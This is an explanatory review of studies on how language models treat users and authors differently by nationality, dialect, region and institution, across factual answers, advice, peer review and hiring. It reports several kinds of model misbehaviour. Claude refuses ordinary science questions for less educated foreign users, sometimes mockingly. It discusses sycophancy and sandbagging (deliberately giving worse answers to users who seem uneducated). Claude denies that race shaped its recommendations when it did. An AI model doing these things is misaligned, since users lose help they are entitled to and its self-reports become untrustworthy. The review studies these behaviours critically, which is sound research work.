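Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. It refused 3.0% of questions from less educated Americans and 3.8% from educated foreigners, so the large increase appeared only for users who were both foreign and less educated. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase. They refused 0.03% and 1.8% of questions from less educated foreigners, slightly below their rates with no biography.

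Claude refused to answer some ordinary science questions. One, from SciQ, was about which type of bomb releases much more of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do. Claude correctly chose nuclear bombs when it was given no biography, but it declined to discuss explosives with the Russian villager and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. It also refused a question about when ovulation occurs, calling it unrelated to the user's interests. Poole-Dayan and colleagues list this reply under Iranian users, but it mentions "your Russian village", so it is unclear which biography produced it.

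The researchers read the refusals and marked those with condescending, patronizing or mocking language. They found it in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users and less than 1% of its refusals to highly educated users. If the 43.7% rate held for less educated foreigners in particular, roughly 5 of every 100 questions they asked would have received a reply with such language.

Many of the quoted replies imitate the user. When asked about investing, Claude began with a stage direction, "speaks in simple, broken English", and explained that people in its village did not worry about such things. When asked what a monkey would learn in a human household, it answered in a heavy invented dialect. A few replies were correct, including "A bar graph, Alexei" in response to a question about charts. A test that measured only accuracy would have given that reply full marks.

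How researchers count refusals can also determine whether they find a difference between countries. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models how they would feel about, for example, renting a room to a person with a mental health condition. The prompts gave the nationality of the person described, not of the user. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models never refused.

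Many bias tests discard refusals before scoring, which would have removed this difference. Missing some refusals can also distort the result. In a second set of prompts, Llama 3.1 refused 1.76 times as often for North Koreans, but the measured ratio fell to 1.15 when the search for refusals missed 20 replies that spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe. Counting refusals as failures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did, keeps them in the score, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model gave a wrong answer or no answer.

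### Why a biography might lower accuracy

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest several causes but did not test them directly. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user believes. Raters who know little about a topic may prefer replies that confirm their mistakes, and a model trained on their ratings may learn to give people the answers they expect. A related idea, from earlier work by Perez and colleagues, is sandbagging. Here it means that a model endorses misconceptions or gives wrong information when the user seems uneducated, even though it could do better.

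If a model is fitting its answers to a less educated user's presumed beliefs, it should do worst on questions with a popular wrong answer. GPT-4 and Llama 3 partly fit this prediction. For less educated users, they lost significant accuracy on the 437 TruthfulQA questions written to trap models, but not on the other 380. Claude didn't fit it, because it did about equally badly on both sets of questions and its largest losses were on SciQ, where there is often no popular misconception to repeat.

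A later experiment also gives little support to the idea that personal details make models more deferential. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested how often nine models agreed with users' wrong answers to factual questions, with and without a profile of the user. Eight agreed about equally often in both cases, and the ninth agreed less often when it had the profile. But those users stated their beliefs, whereas a model in the biographies test would have had to guess the user's beliefs from a life story.

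Excessive caution seems to explain Claude's refusals better. In one refusal, Claude told a villager that the terminology seemed outside their experience and that it "would not want to guess and possibly mislead you". Poole-Dayan and colleagues think training on human ratings may encourage this kind of withholding. They also point to prejudice in the training text, since native English speakers tend to judge non-native speakers as less intelligent and less competent.

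The imitations of the villager suggest that the model may also have taken the biography for a persona at times, since the prompt never explained whose biography it was. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) saw the same confusion in *Who's Asking?* when they put one-sentence descriptions of the user before factual questions. After a description of an orthodontist, a model replied that it couldn't name the river at a European gorge because its own knowledge was in dentistry.

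Akpinar and colleagues analyzed 2,000 cases in which a description from an unrelated field changed whether the answer was correct. The model claimed not to know something in 868 of them, took on the user's identity in 35, and refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user in 206. For example, when a professional swimmer from Colombia asked who invented the hovercraft, the model replied that the question didn't seem related to the swimmer's background.

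In most of these explanations, the model has the information but fails to use it. Zhang and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.3 with 18 user identities, such as "high school" and "PhD", none of which was a country. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell true answers from false ones. The probe was right 86% to 87% of the time for every identity, while the accuracy of the model's answers varied by up to 3.8%. The user's identity apparently changed the model's answers more than it changed the information the model had. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) attributes similar errors to profiles and chat histories that pull a model toward wrong answers that suit the user. This could happen to a user from any country.

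### Tests on newer models

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 are all early-2024 models. Nobody appears to have published a full rerun of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, and the studies of newer models cover only parts of it.

Akpinar and colleagues' results suggest that much of Claude's problem was specific to its generation of models. Unrelated user descriptions cut the accuracy of Claude 3 Sonnet, which is from the same generation as Claude 3 Opus, from 87.6% to 60.0% on trivia questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 92.8% to 92.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 93.3%. The newer models still lost accuracy on biomedical research questions, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 53.2% to 44.1% and DeepSeek-R1 from 45.1% to 41.8%. The descriptions mostly gave a job or an interest, so these results show how easily irrelevant details affect a model's answers, not how it treats a nationality.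 The prompt also told the models to be objective and accurate, which reduced the losses.

Newer models also differ in how much their scores vary with the user's stated identity. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice exam questions, by calculating how far a model's score for each identity was from its average across all 18. The typical distance was 0.35 points for Llama 3.3 and 0.52 for Qwen3, but 4.5 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

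A closer follow-up is Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, whose users introduced themselves as a White, Black or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL then had to complete sentences from Wikipedia. Gemma failed to complete the task 1.8 percentage points less often for the Singaporean than for the White user, and 7.5 points more often for the Black user. Qwen never refused. Most of the failures were not safety refusals, since only 38 of 1,743 were outright refusals and the rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. The White user gave no country, so this comparison mixes race with nationality. It does show that a foreign nationality need not increase refusals. (The same study also signaled identity through dialect.)

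The broadest recent evidence concerns requests for help, not factual questions. Martorell and colleagues put the user's country in the system prompt of 24 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Most requests were about gaining power or taking it from someone else, such as winning a promotion that would displace a superior. A control set contained sensitive requests that didn't shift power. The models refused users from China more often than users from the United States in every category, including the control.

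The differences appear to be small, though the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the user's country. Swapping the countries of the user and the affected person changed the average refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points. But refusals rose when either person was from China or an allied country, so the two effects can partly cancel in a swap.

American users do not always get more help. Martorell and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which models refused more often when an American asked for a joke mocking Chinese people than when a Chinese person asked for one mocking Americans. Responses to requests like these may depend on who could be harmed, which is not a consideration when someone from Iran asks a science question.

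## Region guessed from a name, dialect or spelling

A user who asks "Which takeaway should I order from?" hasn't named a country, but an American would probably have written "takeout". If the reply differs from the one an American would get, the model may have inferred that the user is British or Australian and changed its judgment because of that. Researchers need to measure the inference and its effect on the judgment separately, because a model can identify a user as British and still give its usual answer. It can also react to an unfamiliar word without connecting it to any country.

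Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, measured both steps, though for race in the United States rather than region. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 for medical, legal and salary advice, signaling the user's race through a direct statement, a first name, a dialect or an earlier chat. To measure the guess, they had each model label the user as Black, White or unknown. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, Llama and GPT-5.2 chose that label more than 99% of the time. When the only cue was African American English, a variety spoken mainly by Black Americans, they chose it 14.5% and 9.7% of the time, respectively. An earlier chat led to that label in under 2% of cases.

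The models' guesses about a user's race were sometimes associated with different advice. GPT-5.2 suggested salaries about $1,240 higher to users it had labeled Black than to those it had labeled White, after adjustment for the question, the prompt's readability and the race the cue signaled. Its medical and legal advice did not differ significantly by label. OLMo never labeled a user Black because of dialect, yet its advice changed more with dialect than that of the other two models. Either the wording itself affected OLMo's advice, or OLMo relied on an association that didn't show in its labels.

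First names had little influence on either step. GPT-5.2 labeled between 8.6% and 35.6% of users with typically Black names as Black, depending on which list the names came from, and the models' advice barely differed between Black and White names. These results may not hold for names from different countries. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) describes work by Pawar and colleagues in which models gave more stereotyped replies for names common in some cultures than for names common in others.

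Spelling has received less attention. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) finds that American English has an advantage over British English in the training data, in how models split words into tokens, and in the text they produce. A model may therefore give a British user American spelling without having guessed the user's region. Nobody appears to have tested whether writing "colour" instead of "color" changes a model's accuracy or its advice.

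### Reading the guess from inside the model

A model may decline to name a user's race even if it has information about it. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore looked at activations, the internal numbers a network calculates as it processes text. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, using introductions in which users stated their age, gender, race or social class, or none of these. They then applied the probes to simulated chats in which the user never gave this information but asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically linked to a particular group.

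By the end of chats with stereotypically Asian content, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of cases for Gemma and 24.6% for Llama, compared with 7.4% and zero after neutral chats. The models almost never named the stereotyped group when the user asked "What is my race?", but the assumption still affected a story that Llama wrote. When a user asked for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

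A probe shows only that the activations contain information about a trait, so the researchers also changed the activations to see whether the output changed. This technique, called steering, multiplies the probe's weights for a group by a chosen factor and adds the result to the activations before the model produces its next token. In some chats, the user had stated one identity but discussed things that stereotypes link to another. Steering toward the stated identity made the models mention it more often. When the factor was too large, the reply contained only the group's name.

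Steering toward "no information" didn't work as well. Replies to indirect questions, such as the festival request, mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than without steering. So the direction the probes found in the activations does affect the output, but the method was better at replacing a guess than at removing one. The experiment didn't include region, and its chats contained far more stereotypes than most real ones would.

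### The Oxford study

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), Kearney, Binns and Gal of Oxford University took 8,011 real chats from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people talked to various chatbots and reported details such as their age, ethnicity and region. They added the same new questions to the end of each chat and compared the answers of Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. There were at least 100 questions in each of five areas: medical advice, legal rights, eligibility for US government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. All were in English, and the right answer didn't depend on who was asking.

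Both models' answers changed with the user's region of birth, region of residence, age and religion. In some subject areas, some of these groups got significantly different answers from the reference group on at least half the questions. On factual questions, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent, older users were more likely to get the answer that American conservatives favor, and women were more likely than men to get the one that liberals favor. The models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users with the same job offer, but the average gap was never much more than $400.

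The figure of half the questions overstates the size of the effect. For yes-or-no questions, Kearney and colleagues measured the probability of "Yes", not the model's answer. With thousands of chats per question, a shift too small to change the answer can still be statistically significant. For the medical and legal questions, they also chose the versions that each model was least certain about, where small influences matter most. They could not separate region from ethnicity, because most Black participants were from Africa and most African participants were Black.

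A follow-up, *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026), recorded the actual answers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. Region was again among the traits with the largest differences, along with religion and ethnicity. Even the two most different groups differed on at most about 2.5 of 50 questions and by at most $571 in recommended salary. Individual chats, however, could change the salary by as much as $20,000.

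The Oxford experiment didn't test whether the models had guessed who the users were. In the follow-up, the much larger Kimi K2.6 tried to identify seven traits of the PRISM users, but region wasn't one of them. For only two traits, gender and English proficiency, did it do better than it would have by always naming the most common group. Probes on Llama and Gemma generally did slightly better than chance. Models can apparently infer much less about users from real chats than from the simulated ones.

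The topics users had discussed predicted the salary advice better than the group they belonged to. Chats about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, and chats about budgets or job searches led to lower ones. Gemma's recommendations for two users from the same group differed by $1,494 on average if they had discussed the same topic and by $1,678 if they hadn't. For two users from different groups, those gaps were only $14 and $3 larger, respectively.

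The topics users discuss can still produce regional differences. Users in Europe and the Americas talked about pets more than users elsewhere. For no obvious reason, the language models were more likely to tell people who had discussed pets to see a doctor, and users from those two regions did get that advice more often. Hiding users' locations would not remove such a difference, because it comes from what they discuss. However, topic explained only part of the pattern, since adding it to the statistical model reduced the influence of the demographic traits by about 14%.

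### Judging people by their dialect

The users in the studies above were asking for advice, but models can also judge someone else from a sample of their writing, as an employer might use one to screen applicants. The best-known experiment of this kind is now mainly of historical interest because the newest model it tested was GPT-4. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the matched guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers, in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). The researchers tested 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tweets in African American English and in standard American English, including 2,019 tweets with standard translations.

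The researchers inserted each tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and measured the probability of words like "intelligent" or "lazy" coming next. They then compared each word's probability for dialect tweets with its probability for standard English tweets. The models associated the dialect with negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison for 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers.

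GPT-4's top adjectives were all positive, including "passionate" and "intelligent", when the prompt named African Americans, but they included "suspicious" and "aggressive" when the prompt used African American English instead. A test that only named the group would not have detected this prejudice. Larger models processed the dialect better but showed a stronger bias against its speakers, so difficulty understanding the text is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

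*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) studied dialects tied more closely to region. It used 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Alemannic. GPT-4o translated the texts into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. Ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, were given a dialect text and its translation, presented as the work of two different writers. In one task, the models recommended which writer should visit each of two job-fair stalls, such as one hiring farmworkers and one hiring psychiatrists.

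GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on the tasks about education, on a scale where 1 means always making the stereotypical choice, 0 means no preference and −1 means always making the opposite choice. This means it gave the dialect writer the job associated with less education more than 95% of the time. Because the model saw both writers together and had to assign them differently, even a slight preference could produce the same choice almost every time. The score therefore measures how consistently the model favored one writer, not how harshly it would rate a dialect writer alone. Larger models again tended to be more biased than smaller ones from the same family.

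Guessing where a writer lives from German dialect is easier to defend than guessing their education, because dialect speakers are more concentrated outside the cities. But the two texts in each pair had the same content, so they gave no evidence that one writer knew less than the other.

### Recommendations and answers for dialect speakers

Dialect had a much smaller effect when users asked for recommendations. In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues asked seven models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, to recommend American universities and neighborhoods. They then used official statistics to find what share of people in each place were of the user's race. Writing in a dialect changed this share little, if at all. Mentioning activities or organizations stereotypically linked to a race changed it more, and stating the race changed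 it most.

The models often denied this influence. Kantharuban and colleagues asked after each list whether the user's race had affected it. For Black users, the neighborhoods that Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested were on average 12.5% Black when the user had given no hint of race, 17.1% when the user had given a cue but Claude denied that race played a role, and 36.5% when Claude said that it had. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it ignored a cue.

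Indian English had a clearer effect on restaurant suggestions. In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) gave six models lists of 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants and asked for the best 20. Llama 3.1 70B included an average of 3.8 more Indian restaurants when the request was in Indian English rather than Southern American English, and 5.9 more when it mixed Hindi and English. Mistral Small 3.1 included 3.1 more for Indian English, while gpt-oss-120b showed no significant difference. The requests did not ask for Indian food, though some users would welcome the extra Indian restaurants.

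The correct answer to a factual question doesn't depend on the dialect it is asked in. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a program to rewrite exam and search questions in six varieties of English but left the answer choices unchanged. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 71.5% in standard American English to 68.8% in Indian English and 68.7% in Singaporean English. On SciQ, it fell from 97.7% to 96.5% and 96.1%, respectively.

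Pan and colleagues also report drops of around 20%, but these count only questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English. They therefore include answers that changed from right to wrong but not those that changed from wrong to right. Gemma 2B's overall MMLU accuracy, for example, was 34.1% in both standard and Singaporean English, yet this method gives a drop of 21.6 points, because rewriting the questions changed many of its answers in both directions.

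### Separating the region from the wording

Rewriting a question in Singaporean English changes its grammar as well as the region it implies, and the new grammar may make the question harder for the model to process. Pan and colleagues found that three grammatical features could each account for at least 45% of the lost accuracy on the questions they affected. One was using "it" in place of "there", as in "It's a problem with the car." Leaving out "the" rarely lowered accuracy. These differences suggest that accuracy fell more because of particular constructions than because of where the speaker seemed to be from.

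Matched rewrites, like those in the German study, keep the meaning the same, so a difference in judgments can't come from dialect speakers writing about other subjects. But the two versions may not be equally easy to read. To check whether this explained the bias, Bui and colleagues also randomly changed letters and words in the standard German texts. Except on friendliness, the models judged the dialect writers more stereotypically than the writers of the altered texts, so the bias was not just a reaction to text that looked wrong.

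Stating the region in standard English avoids the problem because the question stays the same. But a model may respond differently to a stated identity than to one it infers. Hofmann and colleagues found more prejudice when the text was in the dialect than when the prompt named the group. But in most of their comparisons, Bui and colleagues found more bias when the prompt said that someone wrote in a dialect than when it showed the dialect. Tonneau and colleagues found that the gap between Black and White users reversed between cues in eight of nine combinations of model and task.

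Combining the two controls gives a clearer answer. In an invented example, a model answers 90% of questions correctly in standard English, 89% when the user adds "I'm from Singapore", and 85% in Singaporean English with no stated country. Most of the loss seems to come from the wording. The tester can check this by adding "I'm from Canada" to the Singaporean English questions. A guess that the user is from Singapore probably caused the loss if accuracy rises to 89%, and probably didn't if it stays at 85%.

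## Attributing the same text to authors of different nationalities

A tester can also change an author's apparent region by telling the model that someone from another country wrote the same text. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, did this with four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, DeepSeek Reasoner from China, and Mistral Large from France. These versions date from November 2024 to January 2025, and all four companies have since released newer models.

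### Ten versions of each prompt

The four models each wrote 50 short statements of "the right position to hold" on each of 24 topics, including vaccination mandates, renewable energy and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), and briefly explained each rating. The models rated every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings in total.

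In the blind condition, the prompt didn't mention an author. Four other versions attributed the statement to a human, described either as "a person" or as a person from China, France or the United States. The remaining five attributed it to a language model, either an unspecified one or one of the four in the experiment. No human had written any of the statements, so the human attributions were all false.

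Subtracting the blind rating separates the effect of the attribution from the model's disagreement with the statement itself. But mentioning any author can change the rating. When the statement was attributed to "a person", o3-mini's average agreement rose by 0.67 percentage points, while the other three models' agreement fell slightly. The "a person" version is therefore a useful second baseline, and the French and American versions show whether other nationalities have the same effect as a Chinese one.

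In the blind condition, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of a rating model with a writing model, and mostly around 95% or higher. In *AI evaluates texts without bias* (2025), a University of Zurich press release about the study, Spitale concluded that there was "no LLM war of ideologies". However, a model can give high ratings to statements that contradict each other. On the structure of healthcare systems, o3-mini wrote in favor of combining public funding with private innovation, DeepSeek favored several regulated insurers, and Grok 2 and Mistral favored a single public insurer. Average agreement on this topic was still above 85% for every pairing.

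Some of this agreement may come from "agreement bias", which Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026) describe in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* as a tendency to agree with the statement in the prompt whatever the question is. Taiwan was the clearest exception in Germani and Spitale's data. Without any attribution, DeepSeek's average agreement was 91.7% with its own statements on Taiwan and 56.3% with Grok 2's.

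### The effect of "a person from China"

On average, all four models agreed less with a text when the prompt attributed it to an author from China. DeepSeek's agreement fell the most, by 6.18 points compared with the blind condition. On the three topics in international politics (Taiwan's sovereignty, the war in Ukraine and the war in Gaza), agreement fell by 24.43 points for DeepSeek, 14.22 for Grok 2, 4.51 for Mistral and 2.64 for o3-mini.

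Mistral's fall was not statistically significant, although o3-mini's smaller fall was. This can happen because the test Germani and Spitale used compares the ranks of the ratings, not their averages. A few very large drops can lower an average considerably while hardly changing the ranks of the other ratings.

The effect depended heavily on the topic. International politics made up an eighth of the statements but accounted for about half of the overall fall in DeepSeek's agreement. The published averages imply a fall of about 3.6 points on the other 21 topics. DeepSeek's agreement fell by 23.19 points on Ukraine and rose by 1.17 on Gaza, which implies a fall of roughly 51 points on Taiwan.

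On Gaza, the effect was small and reversed. DeepSeek agreed slightly more with Chinese authors than in the blind condition, and 1.47 points less with American ones. Mistral's agreement rose by 0.9 points for Chinese authors and fell by 1.78 for American ones. Chinese authorship had no visible effect on the environmental topics. On healthcare, the models agreed less with American authors, and Grok 2 showed the largest effect.

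### The Taiwan example

Some ratings changed far more than the averages. In the best-known example, DeepSeek rated a statement by Grok 2 that called for recognizing Taiwan as a sovereign state. When the statement was attributed to "a person", DeepSeek gave it 85%, and its comments were mainly about the argument's coherence. When the same text was attributed to "a person from China", DeepSeek gave it 0%. Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to follow the One-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China, and so should not support independence.

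Germani and Spitale published three similar cases, one of them with an American author:

| Statement | Rated by | "A person" | Named country | Reason for the lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan is a sovereign state | DeepSeek | 85% | China: 0% | Conflicts with the One-China principle |
| The media should be independent | DeepSeek | 95% | China: 20% | Conflicts with China's state-controlled media |
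| Ukraine deserves support against Russia | DeepSeek | 95% | China: 15% | Departs from China's official neutrality |
| Healthcare should be universal and publicly funded | Grok 2 | 95% | United States: 0% | Doesn't match the American system |

The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the pattern, so the cases don't show how large a typical change was. Each model rated each statement only once per condition, so chance may have contributed to any single pair of ratings. The averages are more reliable because they cover hundreds or thousands of statements.

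In all four cases, the model compared the statement with the policy of the author's country, although the prompt asked how far the model agreed with the text. An author's nationality may make an opinion surprising, but it does not affect whether Taiwan should be recognized or healthcare should be public. The changes in the model's answers are therefore speaker effects, whatever caused them.

### Prejudice, implausibility or a political rule

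One possible cause is prejudice against Chinese people that the models learned from their training text. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* describes research by He and Xie that found such prejudice among Americans, who rated Chinese people in China especially low on trustworthiness, morality and warmth. They rated Japanese people in Japan about the same as East Asians living in the United States. A model with a general prejudice against Chinese people should agree less with Chinese authors on every topic, including when they support their own government.

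The results on the environment and Gaza don't fit that prediction, and prejudice against Chinese people can't explain why support for public healthcare scored lower when it was attributed to an American. Prejudice could still explain some of the smaller drops in agreement. All four models agreed less with Chinese authors on COVID-19 policies and public health, though those topics include lockdowns and health surveillance, on which China's government has well-known policies.

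Germani and Spitale favor a different explanation, that the models predict people will share their government's views and judge the text against the predicted view. If so, agreement should fall wherever a statement conflicts with the policy of the author's country, and change little or not at all elsewhere. DeepSeek's ratings on the three topics about information fit this pattern well. Attributing the text to a Chinese author made no significant difference on health misinformation or the regulation of social media, but it greatly lowered agreement on media freedom and government influence.

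If this explanation is right, the attribution worked somewhat like a persona. The model would have answered as an imagined Chinese citizen even though the prompt asked for its own rating, much as some models in Akpinar and colleagues' experiment took on the user's identity. Germani and Spitale call this a "procedural shortcut" and distinguish it from explicit xenophobia. The shortcut can still harm people because it assigns the government's opinions to everyone in the country. For example, a Chinese journalist who argues for a free press would get a lower rating than an anonymous author of the same article.

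A third possibility is that DeepSeek's training taught it to defend the Chinese government's position. In that case, it should reject support for Taiwan's independence no matter who wrote it, but it gave an 85% rating when the text was attributed to "a person." Models from other countries should also show no such effect, but Grok 2 fell by 14.22 points on international politics.

But a narrower rule that applies only when the prompt mentions China would fit more of the evidence. DeepSeek gave one of Grok 2's pro-independence statements 50% in the blind condition, but gave a very similar one 0% when the prompt said that the author was "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China". Germani and Spitale found that DeepSeek, in the chain of reasoning it writes before answering, weighed the quality of the argument against the official Chinese position. They also acknowledge that training on human feedback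 might reward models for repeating official views on controversial subjects.

Two further tests could help separate these explanations. The first would attribute the Taiwan statement to "a person from France who has visited China". A large fall in agreement would suggest that DeepSeek reacts to any mention of China, not to the author's nationality. The second would use a statement that Taiwan belongs to China and vary whether its author is Chinese, Taiwanese or American. Prejudice would lower agreement with the Chinese author, an expectation about national views would lower it with the Taiwanese author, and a fixed political rule would produce high agreement with all three.

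### Ratings near the ceiling

The second test would need statements that start with lower ratings. Because the models wrote what they considered the right positions, most statements started at around 95%, so their ratings could rise by only about 5 points but fall by as many as 95. If a model added 20 points when a view fit the author's country and subtracted 20 when it didn't, a statement that started at 95% could only rise to 100% or fall to 75%. The average change would be −7.5 points, even though the intended adjustments were the same size. For a statement that started at 50%, the average change would be zero.

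The ceiling may partly explain the small rise on Gaza, and it makes the overall fall of 6.18 points hard to interpret. The models rarely wrote statements they disagreed with, so the experiment provides little evidence about how they would treat a Chinese author who defends an unpopular position of the Chinese government. A fairer overall comparison would include equal numbers of statements that agree and disagree with each government.

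### Grades, peer reviews and job applications

The University of Zurich warns in its press release that effects like these could cause serious problems in hiring and academic reviewing. But Germani and Spitale measured only agreement, and those tasks usually require judging quality. A teacher can give a high grade to a well-argued essay while rejecting its conclusion. DeepSeek's comments on the Taiwan statement suggest that the difference matters, since they discussed the argument's coherence under one attribution and the author's expected loyalties under the other. If asked, DeepSeek might have rated the coherence the same in both cases.

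The closest evidence on judgments of quality comes from peer review. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate 330 economics papers for a leading journal. They attributed each paper to authors at six universities in turn and also presented it anonymously. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 all rated papers higher when they were attributed to authors at MIT or Harvard than when they were anonymous. Gemma gave lower ratings to papers attributed to the University of Cape Town, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Chulalongkorn University in Thailand, and Claude gave much lower ratings to those attributed to Chulalongkorn.

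These results could reflect the country or the reputation of the university's economics department. Pataranutaporn and colleagues note that they did not examine the effect of location. Separating the two would require comparing famous and little-known universities within each country.

A university's prestige can affect a model's judgments even when the country stays the same. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o-mini review ten papers attributed to invented authors at four American universities. The model scored the same papers lower on quality when the authors were at Bridgewater State or California State University, Stanislaus, than when they were at Harvard or Stanford. Some authors had Chinese or Indian names, but the results varied so little that the researchers combined these names with Asian American ones. This makes a large penalty for Chinese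 names unlikely in that setting, although every author had an American affiliation.

Evidence on prestige is mixed. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) found that models consistently favored highly ranked institutions, and that some biases were clearer in the probabilities the models assigned to possible ratings than in the ratings themselves. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) found almost no effect in two open-weight models that reviewed 165 submissions to a machine learning conference. Qwen2.5-VL gave average scores of 7.43 to anonymous papers, 7.44 to those from prestigious institutions and 7.38 to those from invented, modest-sounding ones.

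However, those reviewers barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. When the models saw only the text of anonymous papers, their average scores stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group, from clear rejections to clear acceptances, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. A model that gives almost every paper a 7 will show little bias about authors, but it also isn't judging the papers carefully.

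Scores can also differ by country when the model has no information about the author. In *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Kurt (2024) had GPT-4o-mini score 117,650 articles from their titles and abstracts. According to *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026), the scores varied with the first author's country even though the prompt didn't include it. Because the articles were different, the variation could reflect their quality, subjects or English.

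Tests of essay grading have mostly varied traits other than nationality. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of education research, describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical student writing differently depending on the student's race, social class or school. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports larger scoring errors for non-native English writers when the model correctly recognized them as non-native. That comparison involves different essays, and those most easily recognized as non-native may also be harder to score.

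In a hiring study, *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés. The versions had the same work history, education and skills but differed in the candidate's gender and ethnic background. The six backgrounds included Arab, Asian and Hispanic, but the researchers did not vary nationality itself. All five models estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, while differences between ethnic groups were less consistent across models.

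*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) directly varied the country of people making academic requests and found that its effect depended on the test's format. Five models played a professor receiving requests for papers, data or a CV. They approved every request when each arrived alone, whatever the country. When they had to choose between one person from the richer countries of the Global North and one from the Global South, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the South, while two small open-weight models favored the North.

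The large models' preference mostly followed national income. It was strong for people from low-income countries and weak or absent when the two countries were equally rich. A preference for someone who probably can't afford a journal subscription is easier to justify than a lower grade for the same essay. This pattern also means that large models don't always favor people from rich countries.

### Hiding the author

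The University of Zurich's first recommendation is to remove information about the author from the prompt. Pataranutaporn and colleagues and Howell and colleagues recommend the same for peer review. This is the most direct remedy, since a model can't react to "a person from China" if the phrase isn't there. But in some tasks it also removes relevant information, such as whether a witness was in the country where an event took place.

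Removing the names from a text does not always hide who wrote it. In Howell and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers after the researchers removed the names. The model had no internet access, but it had seen the titles and names in earlier versions of the papers or in press coverage. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts to stop it from recognizing the papers.

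The text may also reveal a region through its style. *Invisible Filters* (2025) compared anonymized job interviews with Indian and British participants. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash both gave the Indian transcripts lower scores for hireability. Across hireability and the other affected measures, median scores were 2 to 2.75 for Indian participants and 2.75 to 3.25 for British ones. The participants gave different answers, so the gap doesn't prove that the models were unfair, but removing names didn't eliminate it.

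Rewriting a text to disguise its author can have side effects. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) studied a related problem, models' tendency to prefer their own answers. Small wording changes reduced this tendency in DeepSeek-V3, but paraphrasing that removed the remaining clues to authorship reversed the improvement.

The university also suggests running the same evaluation with and without the source, or comparing the results with another model's. The first comparison is a small paired test, so each version needs several runs. It can miss an effect if the ratings are already near the top of the scale.

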